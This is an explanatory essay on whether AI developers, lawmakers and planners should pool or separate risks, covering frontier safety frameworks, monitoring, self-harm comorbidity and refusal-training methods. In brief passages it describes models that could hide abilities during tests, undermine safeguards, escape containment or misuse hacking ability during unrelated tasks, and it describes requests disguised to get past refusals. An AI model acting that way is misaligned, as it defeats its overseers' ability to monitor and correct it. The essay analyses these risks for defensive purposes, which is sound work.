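OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. The table shows what its framework, last updated in April 2025, requires at the High threshold.

| | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large-scale use inside OpenAI |
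| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not required | Not required |

The differences follow from how each ability could lead to harm. A model that speeds up AI research doesn't give a terrorist much direct help, so a filter on users' questions would achieve little. A model that can hack might break out of the systems OpenAI uses to contain it, so the company has to worry about what the model does during internal work as well as what customers do with it.

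At Critical, however, OpenAI must halt further development in all three categories until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. The framework therefore groups the risks at a level the company hadn't yet worked out, although it separates them at the level where the company expected to operate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets separate thresholds, but recommends the same security level for three of them. It takes its security levels from RAND, a research organisation that ranked protections for model weights by the attackers they should withstand. DeepMind added a level, "2+", which strengthens RAND's level 2 against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

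| Threshold | Security level | DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2+ | Some attacks are hard to defend against, but the people whom the model would help most probably couldn't steal it from a better-protected company |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | Governments might want to steal the model, but defenders can automate their work and society can adapt |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and social defences may work |
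| Faster AI research | 3 | A thief could use the model to reach other dangerous abilities, though much of the speed comes from a company's wider systems |
| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful models |

DeepMind assigns level 2+ to all three risks, but bases each on a different argument. If defenders adapted slowly to AI-assisted hacking, DeepMind could raise the level for cyberattacks and leave the other two unchanged. A single "misuse" threshold would hide which argument had failed. Separate thresholds can therefore be useful even when their safeguards are identical.

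DeepMind's other safeguards differ more between risks. For misuse, it reviews a model's remaining risks before releasing it outside the company. For automated research, the review also covers high-risk uses inside the company, because a misaligned model could do serious damage there without being released.

### One model at several levels

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But it passed none of the four tests that OpenAI uses as warnings of Critical ability in biology.

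No single level describes Astra well. Using its highest rating would make it Critical overall, and OpenAI would have to treat it as though it could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. If OpenAI used the middle rating instead, Astra would be High, and OpenAI would miss the reason it needed stronger protection. An overall level also makes progress harder to follow, because a later version could become much better at biology without changing a level that cybersecurity had already raised to the top.

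Models' abilities tend to be uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe them as "jagged", with leading systems doing some difficult tasks well and failing at simpler ones. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. But on 10 November, the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

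Anthropic based the November decision more on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress than on what current models had done. For a weapons threshold, a laboratory test can show whether a model helps a novice, but whether research has accelerated depends on the company using the model. Two companies could have the same model, and only the one that had reorganised its work around the model might cross the threshold. An overall level would have to combine facts about the model with facts about the company.

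Even when each risk has its own threshold, the safeguards for one risk can disrupt unrelated work. OpenAI responded to the cyber rating by monitoring all uses of Astra that involve tools, such as running code, whatever the subject. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. An accountant's long spreadsheet job, for example, could stop halfway.

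This drawback may be unavoidable. OpenAI was partly worried about what Astra might do on its own initiative, and a model could misuse its hacking ability during any task. A filter applied only to requests about hacking would miss misuse that occurred during other tasks.

### Which safeguards can serve several risks?

Protecting a model's weights is the clearest case for a shared safeguard. Someone who steals them can remove the filters and use every ability the model has, so preventing one theft protects against bioweapons, cyberattacks and other misuse. A developer also can't secure the model's biological abilities separately, because they are stored in the same weights as the rest.

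The level of protection should therefore match the risk that requires the most. A model that crossed DeepMind's thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and faster AI research would need level 3, because the threshold for faster AI research requires it. This is the only case where using a model's highest rating as its overall level works well. The developer still needs separate thresholds to know which risk requires the most protection.

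Weight security does not prevent misuse by a customer who uses the model through the company's own website, or by an employee who is allowed to use an unfiltered version. It is also useless once a company has published the weights.

Isolation also limits the damage a model can do, whether it is pursuing a goal of its own, following an attacker's instructions or making a mistake. OpenAI put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet after a security incident in the summer of 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company began to require stricter isolation for any work that runs code written by a model.

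Different risks can share only part of a monitoring system. One system can record what a model does, raise an alarm and alert staff, but someone has to specify what it should look for. OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Those signs would help OpenAI notice a model that had started hacking, but probably not a customer who was patiently asking about a pathogen. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used for the work being monitored. Sharing a system reduces that only if the same checks are useful for several risks.

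Filters and access rules depend most on the risk. Anthropic, for example, has separate access programmes for biology and cybersecurity. DeepMind makes roughly this division, noting that security against theft is generally useful for both misuse and automated research, while safeguards on use must differ because different uses lead to harm in each case.

The ability to do AI research may justify shared safeguards because it could bring on several dangers at once. Anthropic argues that this ability alone could speed up progress until every other threat on its list develops very quickly. Its recommendations at that threshold therefore cover theft by governments, misuse by the company's own staff (including its chief executive) and models with dangerous goals. Crossing the threshold can also trigger an outside review of the company's whole risk report, if the company has removed a lot from the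 public version.

### Abilities that are dangerous in combination

A model can stay below every threshold and still be dangerous, because an attack may draw on several abilities at once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that risk categories overlap, for example when an attacker uses a highly autonomous model for a cyberattack. It recommends testing how abilities interact as well as each one alone.

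Suppose an attack has three steps that require different skills, and an unaided attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A developer sets a separate threshold for each skill and requires safeguards for any model that raises the chance of completing a step to 30 per cent. A model that raises all three chances to 20 per cent crosses no threshold, but the attack now succeeds eight times in 1,000. The policy would require safeguards for a less dangerous model that raises one chance to 30 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, although the attack then succeeds three times in 1,000.

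Testing the whole attack should catch a model that is moderately helpful throughout. A single overall level can miss such a model if the developer sets it by taking the highest of the separate results. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers the entire process from design to use. Such tests are slower and harder to run than a set of questions, and someone still has to think of the attack.

OpenAI's framework takes some account of how capabilities combine. It warns that a model that can both hack and work for long periods without direction might get past OpenAI's monitoring and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It lists long-range autonomy, hiding abilities during tests and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which can lead to extra requirements when a model is also rated High in another category.

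These extra requirements fill a gap in the main table, where only the cybersecurity category requires safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, raises particular concern about the cyber threshold for this reason. A model could be High in biology, able to work alone for days, and just below the cybersecurity threshold, and the table would require no protection against what it might do on its own. Under the research category, OpenAI would have to report on those protections, but the framework describes this only as a potential response.

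### More thresholds, more discretion

Each threshold needs a definition, a test and a decision about whether the model has crossed it. The developer usually controls all three, which leaves it a lot of discretion. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the automated research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

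Anthropic then revised the definition twice. In April it explained that "double the rate of progress" referred to AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. This is a demanding standard, because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. In July it added that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. This made the threshold harder to cross, because a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below it.

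Four months after adopting the new wording, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, partly because the definition also counts an acceleration that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. This is some evidence that Anthropic changed the wording in good faith and not to avoid its own rule, though it doesn't show what another company would do with the same freedom.

Critics have made similar complaints about the other two policies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework commits it to little. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports most of DeepMind's latest changes but argues that the policy still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

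Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model with more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI chose the rating itself, but anyone could then check whether it had followed the rule. Since April 2025, it has been able to release a model rated High if it judges the safeguards sufficient, and that judgement is much harder for outsiders to check.

The newer framework also gave OpenAI little guidance for models at the Critical level. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when it had evidence that Astra might already have reached it, the company was still promising a revision. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it worked out new protections.

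Separate thresholds can limit a developer's discretion to relax its safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to do so if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but only in the affected risk area. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Under one overall level, a developer could use a rival's weak biological safeguards to justify weakening its own protections against cyberattacks.

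### Shared thresholds in law

Lawmakers have more reason than companies to prefer simple figures, because they must write rules that many developers can follow and a regulator can check. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act uses this one threshold for bioweapons, cyberattacks and every other large-scale danger.

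Computing power is a crude measure of all of these. Raman and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure it, and that smaller, specialised tools may also do significant harm. A model trained only on biological data could fall far below the limit yet be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger chatbot. The measure may also be getting worse because, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers.

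The best defence of the compute threshold is that it is used only to select models for closer examination. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model could do far more harm, which favours a low threshold. The same number would be a bad basis for blocking questions about biology, because it would block legitimate questions from every biologist who used a large model.

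A developer can also estimate computing power before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The European threshold applies to a large model even if its developer can't say what might go wrong. By contrast, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and measure the relevant ability, so its framework will tend to miss dangers that nobody foresaw. The Act deals with some of the threshold's errors case by case. Regulators can designate models below it, and developers can argue that a model above it is safe enough to be exempt.

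Raman and colleagues also discuss a proposal to define thresholds directly by risk, meaning the likelihood and size of a harm. This would put all dangers on one scale, but estimates for rare disasters are so uncertain that their range may be too wide to set a usable threshold. Developers use capability as an imperfect substitute because it is easier to test.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk using a single measure of harm and a list of causes. The risk must be one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they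 assess these risks, but they choose the capability thresholds themselves.

The shared figure prevents a company from quietly setting a higher death threshold for cyberattacks than for chemical weapons. The company must still work out which abilities would make 50 deaths likely, and the answer will differ between a nerve agent and an attack on a power grid. The words "single incident" matter as much as the number. If 60 people with eating disorders died over a year after separate conversations with a chatbot, the total would exceed 50, but no single incident would come close. Raman and colleagues make a similar criticism of company frameworks, which they say focus on catastrophic events and neglect harms that accumulate, such as discrimination.

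That exclusion is reasonable if another law covers the accumulated harm, as California's companion-chatbot law does for suicide, but it is a problem if lawmakers treat the catastrophe law as covering every harm that matters.

The EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, comes closest to separate thresholds. Developers who sign it must assess each of its four named risks, and OpenAI's legal compliance framework gives each one its own tiers. These risks include harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in 2025, saying it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. A list in law can thus keep a company assessing a risk it had decided to stop tracking. The code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, which restores some of the breadth of a compute threshold but leaves each company to judge which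 ones to add.

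## When is one shared category the better choice?

Like lawmakers who prefer one rule to a long list, some clinicians, emergency planners and security specialists want to handle different dangers together. Saving effort is only one of their reasons.

### One person, several conditions

A system that gives each message a single label can miss the person's other problems. *An umbrella review synthesising published systematic review evidence for self-harm and suicidality* (Baluja and Webb, 2026) combines 14 systematic reviews on eating disorders. Among people with an eating disorder, about 51 per cent had had suicidal thoughts, 40 per cent had injured themselves without intending to die, and 22 per cent had attempted suicide. A chatbot that recognised an eating disorder and therefore never mentioned suicide would fail to ask about a risk that affects a large share of these people.

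Drug problems overlap with eating disorders too. *Psychiatric and medical comorbidities of eating disorders* reports that 27.9 per cent of people with an eating disorder have a substance use disorder at some point in their lives. Tapoi (2022), in *Comorbidity of Substance Use Disorders and Eating Disorders*, reports that 35 per cent of people who seek help for an addiction also meet the criteria for an eating disorder. Specialists in either condition have trouble treating patients who have both.

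People who misuse substances also have a higher risk of suicide. *Association of substance use with suicide mortality* (Athey, Shaff and colleagues, 2024) pooled long-term studies from 12 countries and found 5.58 times as many suicides as expected in this group. The ratio was 5.46 for opioids and 5.39 for alcohol (the abstract misprints the alcohol figure as 65.39). It was 12.37 for women and 5.21 for men. Results varied widely between studies, so these are rough averages.

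The best evidence that sorting itself can hide a risk comes from hospitals. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide-related care among patients who have experienced an opioid-involved overdose*, interviewed 65 patients. Of those whose overdose was unintentional, more than 80 per cent said nobody had discussed suicidal thoughts with them during treatment, although more than 20 per cent reported having such thoughts. It seems that staff didn't raise the subject because they considered the overdose an accident. But that can't be the whole explanation, since 35 per cent of the people who had overdosed on purpose also said nobody had discussed suicidal thoughts with them.

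"Accidental" and "intentional" overdoses are also less distinct than they sound. Of 60 people in inpatient detoxification who had survived an opioid overdose, about 45 per cent said they had felt some desire to die beforehand, and 20 per cent said they had some intention of dying. Estimates vary a lot with the question. *Suicidality as a Predictor of Overdose among Patients with Substance Use Disorders* cites one study in which 58 per cent of people reported a desire to die, and another in which only 6.6 per cent firmly expressed an intention to die.

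All this is a strong reason to ask about suicide whatever problem a person mentions first, but a much weaker reason to treat everyone as suicidal. The suicide rate in the general population is roughly 12 per 100,000 a year, based on figures Roncete and colleagues cite. Multiplying that by 5.58 gives about 66 per 100,000, or one person in 1,500. Nearly everyone with a drug problem therefore needs something other than a suicide intervention this year, and many need it urgently.

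Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, found about five times as many deaths as expected among people with anorexia. Suicide accounted for 21 per cent of deaths and heart problems for 19 per cent. Even without those suicides, people with anorexia would die at roughly four times the expected rate. Most of the studies came from specialist clinics, so the danger is probably lower for the average person who asks a chatbot about skipping meals, but a response that covers only suicide would still leave out most of that danger.

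The overlap argument is an objection to systems that stop checking a message after assigning it one label. Pooling the categories avoids that mistake, but so does letting a message have two labels, which also keeps the information that a pooled label loses.

### One treatment for several disorders

Some psychologists argue that separate diagnoses often share a cause, so one treatment, which they call transdiagnostic, can work for several. Anxiety and depression are the usual example. *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders* cites a survey in which 51 per cent of people who had ever had major depression had also had an anxiety disorder, compared with 11.8 per cent of everyone else.

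The best-known treatment of this kind is the Unified Protocol. Its developers think anxiety, depression and related disorders all involve strong negative emotions and attempts to avoid them. Patients learn to notice their emotions, think about them more flexibly, stop avoiding them and tolerate the physical sensations that come with them. A therapist can learn one method instead of a separate manual for each disorder.

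In a trial published in 2017, researchers at Boston University compared the Unified Protocol with established treatments for single disorders. They recruited 223 adults whose main problem was panic disorder, generalised anxiety, social anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and randomly assigned 88 to the Unified Protocol, 91 to the treatment designed for their own disorder, and 44 to a waiting list. Patients in the two treatment groups had up to 16 sessions. Assessors who didn't know which treatment a patient had received rated the severity of the main disorder from 0 to 8.

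The trial was designed to test whether the treatments were equivalent, which requires more than failing to find a difference. The researchers decided in advance that a gap of 0.75 points or less wouldn't matter to patients, and that the whole confidence interval had to lie within that limit. At the end of treatment, the single-disorder treatments were ahead by 0.25 points. The confidence interval ran from 0.26 points in the Unified Protocol's favour to 0.75 points against it, so the result barely met the standard. Six months later, the gap was 0.16 points and the interval was slightly further inside the limit.

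The shared treatment looked slightly better on some other measures. By the end, 64 per cent of patients in the Unified Protocol group no longer met the criteria for their main diagnosis, compared with 57 per cent in single-disorder treatment and 27 per cent on the waiting list. Patients were also more likely to complete the Unified Protocol than single-disorder treatment (88 per cent against 69). The researchers thought this might be because the protocol includes a module on motivation, which a single-disorder treatment could presumably adopt.

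Later research mostly agrees. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of transdiagnostic cognitive behavioural therapies* (Schaeuffele, Meine and colleagues, 2024) pooled 53 trials with 6,705 participants. In the nine comparisons with disorder-specific therapy, the shared treatments did better by 0.09 of a standard deviation for both depression and anxiety, but neither difference was statistically significant. All 53 trials had possible bias, and their results varied widely.

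Shared treatment can also make care easier to organise, because a clinic that can put people with different diagnoses in the same group doesn't have to wait for enough patients with one diagnosis. *Unified Protocol for the Transdiagnostic Treatment of Emotional Disorders in Group Format* (Peris-Baquero and Osma, 2023) compared group sessions of the Unified Protocol with individual therapy for each patient's own disorder. It found no significant difference in improvement over 15 months among 533 patients in Spain.

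So the case for pooling treatment is good where researchers have tested it. But the Boston trial excluded people at high current risk of suicide and nearly everyone with a recent substance use disorder, and nobody entered it with an eating disorder as their main problem. It therefore mostly left out the people a chatbot's self-harm rule is meant to protect. Schaeuffele and colleagues measured anxiety and depression, which are poor evidence of whether someone is eating or has stopped taking a dangerous combination of drugs.

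The treatment was also tailored to each patient, unlike a shared message. Assessors diagnosed every patient before therapy began, and a therapist then spent weeks applying the same principles to that patient's own fears. A chatbot may have only one message to go on and a few sentences to reply in. The trial shows that one method can suit several anxiety disorders when a trained person adapts it. That is some reason to give a chatbot a broad instruction it can interpret, but not to have it give identical replies.

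*Direct versus indirect psychosocial and behavioural interventions to prevent suicide* (2016) tested whether therapy that addresses suicidal thoughts directly works better than therapy for associated problems, such as depression or hopelessness. A later meta-analysis by van Ballegooijen and colleagues found little difference. Direct therapy was associated with a 28 per cent lower risk of a suicide attempt, and indirect therapy with a 32 per cent lower risk (Psychiatric News, 2024).

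People who favour pooling can point out that the benefits of treatment cross diagnostic boundaries. But the result is at least as useful to people who favour separation, because it suggests that treating someone's particular problem well can reduce their risk of suicide. Van Ballegooijen and colleagues add a practical reason to treat the particular problem. Only about 30 per cent of people with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour seek or use mental health services, partly because of stigma, and some of those who don't might accept help with a problem that embarrasses them less.

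### Planning for every kind of disaster

Emergency planners have tried pooling on a much larger scale. All-hazards planning means preparing for emergencies in general instead of writing a complete plan for each kind. A typical plan has a shared core that covers public warnings, command, evacuation and shelter. Annexes cover what is specific to one kind of emergency, such as an epidemic or a nuclear accident.

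One shared category can be the better choice when different disasters require much the same work. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, describes how the Department of Homeland Security planned for 15 scenarios, from a flu pandemic to a bombing. Officials found that about 80 per cent of the necessary tasks were the same in every scenario. One expert told the auditors that the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 combined five familiar routines, for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

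The department also listed 36 abilities that emergency services needed. The auditors classed 30 as useful for all hazards and six as specific to terrorism. Five of those six concerned prevention, such as gathering intelligence and investigating suspects. Police may be able to prevent a bombing but not a hurricane. After either one, rescuers have to find survivors, treat them and house them.

The figure of 30 out of 36 makes the overlap look larger than it is. It includes "isolation and quarantine" among the shared abilities, although quarantine is useless after most earthquakes. The auditors asked whether each ability served only against terrorism, not whether every disaster requires it. Broad headings also increase the apparent overlap. A single entry covers responding to weapons of mass destruction and to spills of hazardous materials, which hides any difference between them.

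Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast less than three weeks after the report's release, was a severe test. GAO later concluded that the country needed to improve situation assessment, emergency communications, evacuation, search and rescue, logistics, and sheltering. Nearly all of these functions belong to the shared core. GAO also called for more detailed operational plans to support the national plan.

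A plan written only for hurricanes would have needed the same radios, buses and boats, so we can't conclude that separate plans would have worked better. Defenders of all-hazards planning can also argue that the government hadn't really followed it. Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and most of the $11.3 billion in federal grants over the previous four years had gone towards preparing for terrorism. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that officials agreed only that year to shift their focus to all hazards, after complaints from emergency workers.

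Pooling risks still has drawbacks. One hazard took most of the money in a programme called "all-hazards", much as suicide can take most of the attention in a self-harm category. Weaknesses in a shared core also affect planning for every kind of disaster at once. *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management* warns that the phrase "all-hazards" can create a false sense of security, though it accepts that the approach helps people communicate and send aid.

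The planners' experience supports sharing work that is the same whatever caused the emergency. Similarly, an AI company might reasonably have one team on call for urgent cases of every kind. But a chatbot's reply is usually closer to prevention, because it comes before the harm and has to influence what a particular person does next. The items on the planners' list had the least in common when it came to prevention.

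### Requests in disguise

The main security argument for broad categories is that people with bad intentions can choose how to describe their requests. If a developer forbids one subject and permits a closely related one, someone who wants help with a weapon will present the request as belonging to the permitted subject, so every extra distinction gives such people another boundary to try.

Pooling can become the less costly choice when people disguise harmful requests. In the earlier invented example, where a missed case of harm A costs 999, separate rules cost less than pooling as long as the sorter mistook fewer than about 4.7 per cent of messages. At an error rate of 2 per cent, separate rules have a total cost of about 2,430, compared with 3,800 for pooling. Now suppose that five of the 50 people with harmful requests about A disguise them as B, and that half of the disguises work. On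 average, 3.4 harmful requests then get through instead of one, and the cost of separate rules rises to about 4,830, which is more than the cost of pooling.

In that example, only one in 200 messages about A was disguised. A developer who measured the sorter's accuracy on ordinary messages would have found the same 2 per cent error rate as before and concluded that separation was safe. When missing a case could be catastrophic, it therefore makes sense to block a margin of material around such cases, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

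However, people can also disguise requests to fall just outside a broad category. Widening a category helps only if they then have to give up something useful to avoid it, for example by making the request so general that the answer no longer helps them. If they can get the same answer by changing the stated purpose, the wider category blocks more innocent people without much hindering those who mean harm.

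The argument also depends on people having a reason to deceive the system. The student who asks about a pill and alcohol has none, as long as an honest question gets a useful answer. But a strict rule can create a reason if people who self-injure learn from it to hide their self-injury.

The boy who skips meals has a reason to lie and might describe his fasting as a health plan. But a safety margin wide enough to catch him would also include most ordinary questions about dieting, so it makes more sense to ask a question or two before giving advice.

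### One number to remember

The most practical argument for pooling is that people can remember and use a simple rule under pressure. In July 2022 the United States replaced the ten-digit number of its national suicide line with 988, which also takes calls about other mental health crises and about drugs and alcohol. A teacher, a frightened friend or a chatbot can pass on three digits without first working out what is wrong.

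New funding and publicity came with the new number, so a rise in calls after the launch can't show how much the simplicity helped. But 988 does show that one number can connect callers to different services. Callers can press 1 for a veterans' service or 2 to speak to someone in Spanish. Until July 2025, young LGBTQ+ callers could also choose a specialist counsellor. After the government ended that option, they could still reach a general counsellor.

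Specialist helplines can close, as the National Eating Disorders Association's telephone helpline did in 2023, and any chatbot that kept giving out the number sent people to a service that no longer existed. A developer that lists a different line for every condition in every country has to keep checking all of them. A single national number is less likely to close unnoticed, but it helps a caller with an eating disorder only if the person who answers knows what to do or where to transfer the call.

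Simple rules are also easier to audit. GAO complained that without basic, comparable standards for emergency services, it was hard to tell what the federal grants had achieved. A regulator can check in seconds whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, but needs an expert to judge its advice on alcohol withdrawal. If enforcement is weak, a crude rule that companies follow may protect more people than a careful one that regulators don't check.

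Companies may then work towards whatever is easy to check. The standard in the audit of Ash was whether the chatbot gave crisis resources. A company judged only on that would have good reason to interrupt a helpful conversation with a phone number.

People sometimes overestimate how much simplicity saves, too. *Internet-delivered transdiagnostic psychological treatments for individuals with depression, anxiety or both* lists streamlined procedures and shorter diagnostic assessments among the attractions of shared treatment. Schaeuffele and colleagues agree that such treatments promise cheaper training and care, but say researchers still need to establish whether the savings generally appear. Similarly, a company can write one broad rule for its chatbot in less time, but if the rule is vague, the company may spend that time later on disputed cases.

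### When each argument holds

Each of these arguments depends on different facts, so one can apply to a pair of harms when another doesn't. Eating disorders and suicide risk, for example, often occur in the same people but have no common emergency response. A developer who wants to pool two harms therefore needs to know which argument applies.

| Argument for sharing | Strong when | Weak when |
|---|---|---|
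| Overlap | The system would otherwise choose one label and ignore other problems | It can ask about several problems or record more than one label |
| Common treatment | The same response has helped people with each condition | The evidence comes from other conditions, or from weeks of therapy |
| Emergency planning | The work is the same whatever the cause, and someone has tested it | The aim is prevention, or one danger takes most of the resources |
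| Evasion | A miss could be catastrophic, people have reason to lie, and a disguise costs them useful detail | The margin would take in a great many ordinary questions |
| Simplicity | People must act quickly, or nobody can enforce a detailed rule | The easy measure rewards a worse response |

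## How can a system share some parts and separate others?

Emergency planners write one core plan and add an annex for each kind of disaster. Developers can similarly build AI systems that group harms at one stage and separate them at another.

Suicide and self-injury are well suited to a system that shares some parts and separates others. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with experience of suicide, groups the two because they often occur in the same people and because AI systems still have trouble telling what a person intends. But it recommends separate guidance on how to respond. In dialectical behaviour therapy, for example, an urge to self-injure may call for paced breathing, and suicidal thoughts for more intensive safety planning.

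### One detector, several responses

Ash, the mental health chatbot that gave few harmful answers in benchmark tests, has two systems that check for danger separately. One is the chatbot itself, which decides during the conversation whether to mention a crisis line. Its makers trained it on anonymised therapy records and experts' annotations.

The other is a detector that reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. A fast model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, which produces many false positives. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If it confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's answers more closely for up to five turns. The chatbot doesn't have to change the subject, so someone who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago can see the banner and still have an ordinary conversation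 about it.

Ash's designers combined detectors in two ways that have opposite effects on errors. Suppose two detectors each catch 95 per cent of dangerous messages and make their mistakes independently. If the system acts only when both flag a message, it catches about 90 per cent of dangerous messages, with fewer false positives. If it acts when either one flags a message, it misses only one dangerous message in 400, but it also acts on false positives from both. Ash requires agreement between the fast model and the slower one, and lets either the detector or the chatbot offer help.

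In the audit of 20,000 real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues report that the detector missed 80 in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those, which shows how much the second chance matters. The detector had caught another 456 suspected cases. Even if all 456 were genuine, it missed about 15 per cent of the genuine cases. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for urges to self-harm and later used only the code. The detector didn't flag it, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

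Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the automated systems had decided. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. That is reassuring, but six cases are too few to rule out a true success rate as low as 54 per cent. Users who agree to share their data may also differ from those who don't. Ash's maker has a commercial interest in the result, employs most of the authors and has helped fund another author's research. Outsiders can't check the conversations because they are private.

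This design helps only with the harms the detector covers. Ash's detector screens for suicide and self-injury, so the boy who skips meals would have to rely on the chatbot alone.

OpenAI uses broad categories only to select content for closer review. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers flag any content in a general area such as biology or self-harm. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then compares the chatbot's answer with a detailed taxonomy to determine how to respond. A false positive from the classifiers therefore wastes some computing time and perhaps causes a short delay. Because these harms are small, a very low threshold for flagging content is justified.

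Safety Reasoner can't catch messages that the first classifier misses, because it never receives them. If that classifier was trained mainly on messages about suicide, giving Safety Reasoner a careful policy on eating disorders would do little good. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing, and in some launches it used as much as 16 per cent of OpenAI's total.

### Choosing a kind of refusal for each harm

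A detailed taxonomy is useful only if the model has more than one way to respond. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI method for this. Its policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned one of three responses to each narrower category within those areas.

A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for requests about self-harm methods, acknowledges the person's feelings before declining. The third response is to comply, which is right for requests that only resemble harmful ones, such as asking the model to classify a hateful text.

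To train the model, the researchers broke good and bad answers down into simple statements, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". Another language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The training reward was then

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is one of those probabilities, or a score derived from them, and each w is its weight. All the harms shared a grader and a method, but the rules for a good answer depended on the type of response. Declining to help raised the score for a request that deserved a hard refusal and lowered it for a harmless question.

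In human evaluations, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97 per cent of the time and needless refusals 97 per cent of the time. A model trained on people's ratings of answers scored 100 and 85 per cent, so it was slightly safer but refused many more harmless requests.

The human evaluators judged 283 requests that called for an answer, 70 that called for a hard refusal, and none that called for a soft refusal, so these results don't show how well the model spoke to people about self-harm. In automated tests, the style of its soft refusals was poor at first. Its training had included only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as harmless ones, and the style improved when the researchers made the numbers roughly equal. Even if a policy gives a small category its own response, the model may not learn that response if it is trained on too few examples.

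The right kind of response can still offer help that doesn't suit the user. When people rated answers about self-harm, some preferred answers with an American suicide hotline number, which was no use to anyone in another country.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Choosing a response based on the request works badly when the wording hides the purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked in neutral terms how to set off firework material from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms.

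OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, judges what the model's answer would let someone do. The model learns to answer fully, to give only general information that stays within the rules, or to decline and suggest something safer. Its reward is

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. With invented scores, dangerous instructions might be perfectly helpful but unsafe, and earn 1 × 0 = 0. A one-line refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a useful general answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. An answer with a little too much detail might earn 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The model therefore gains by helping as much as it safely can.

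In this method, all categories share the formula and the three kinds of answer, but each has its own written policy for what counts as unsafe. A policy on criminal advice, for instance, can allow an overview of how car thieves work but not step-by-step instructions.

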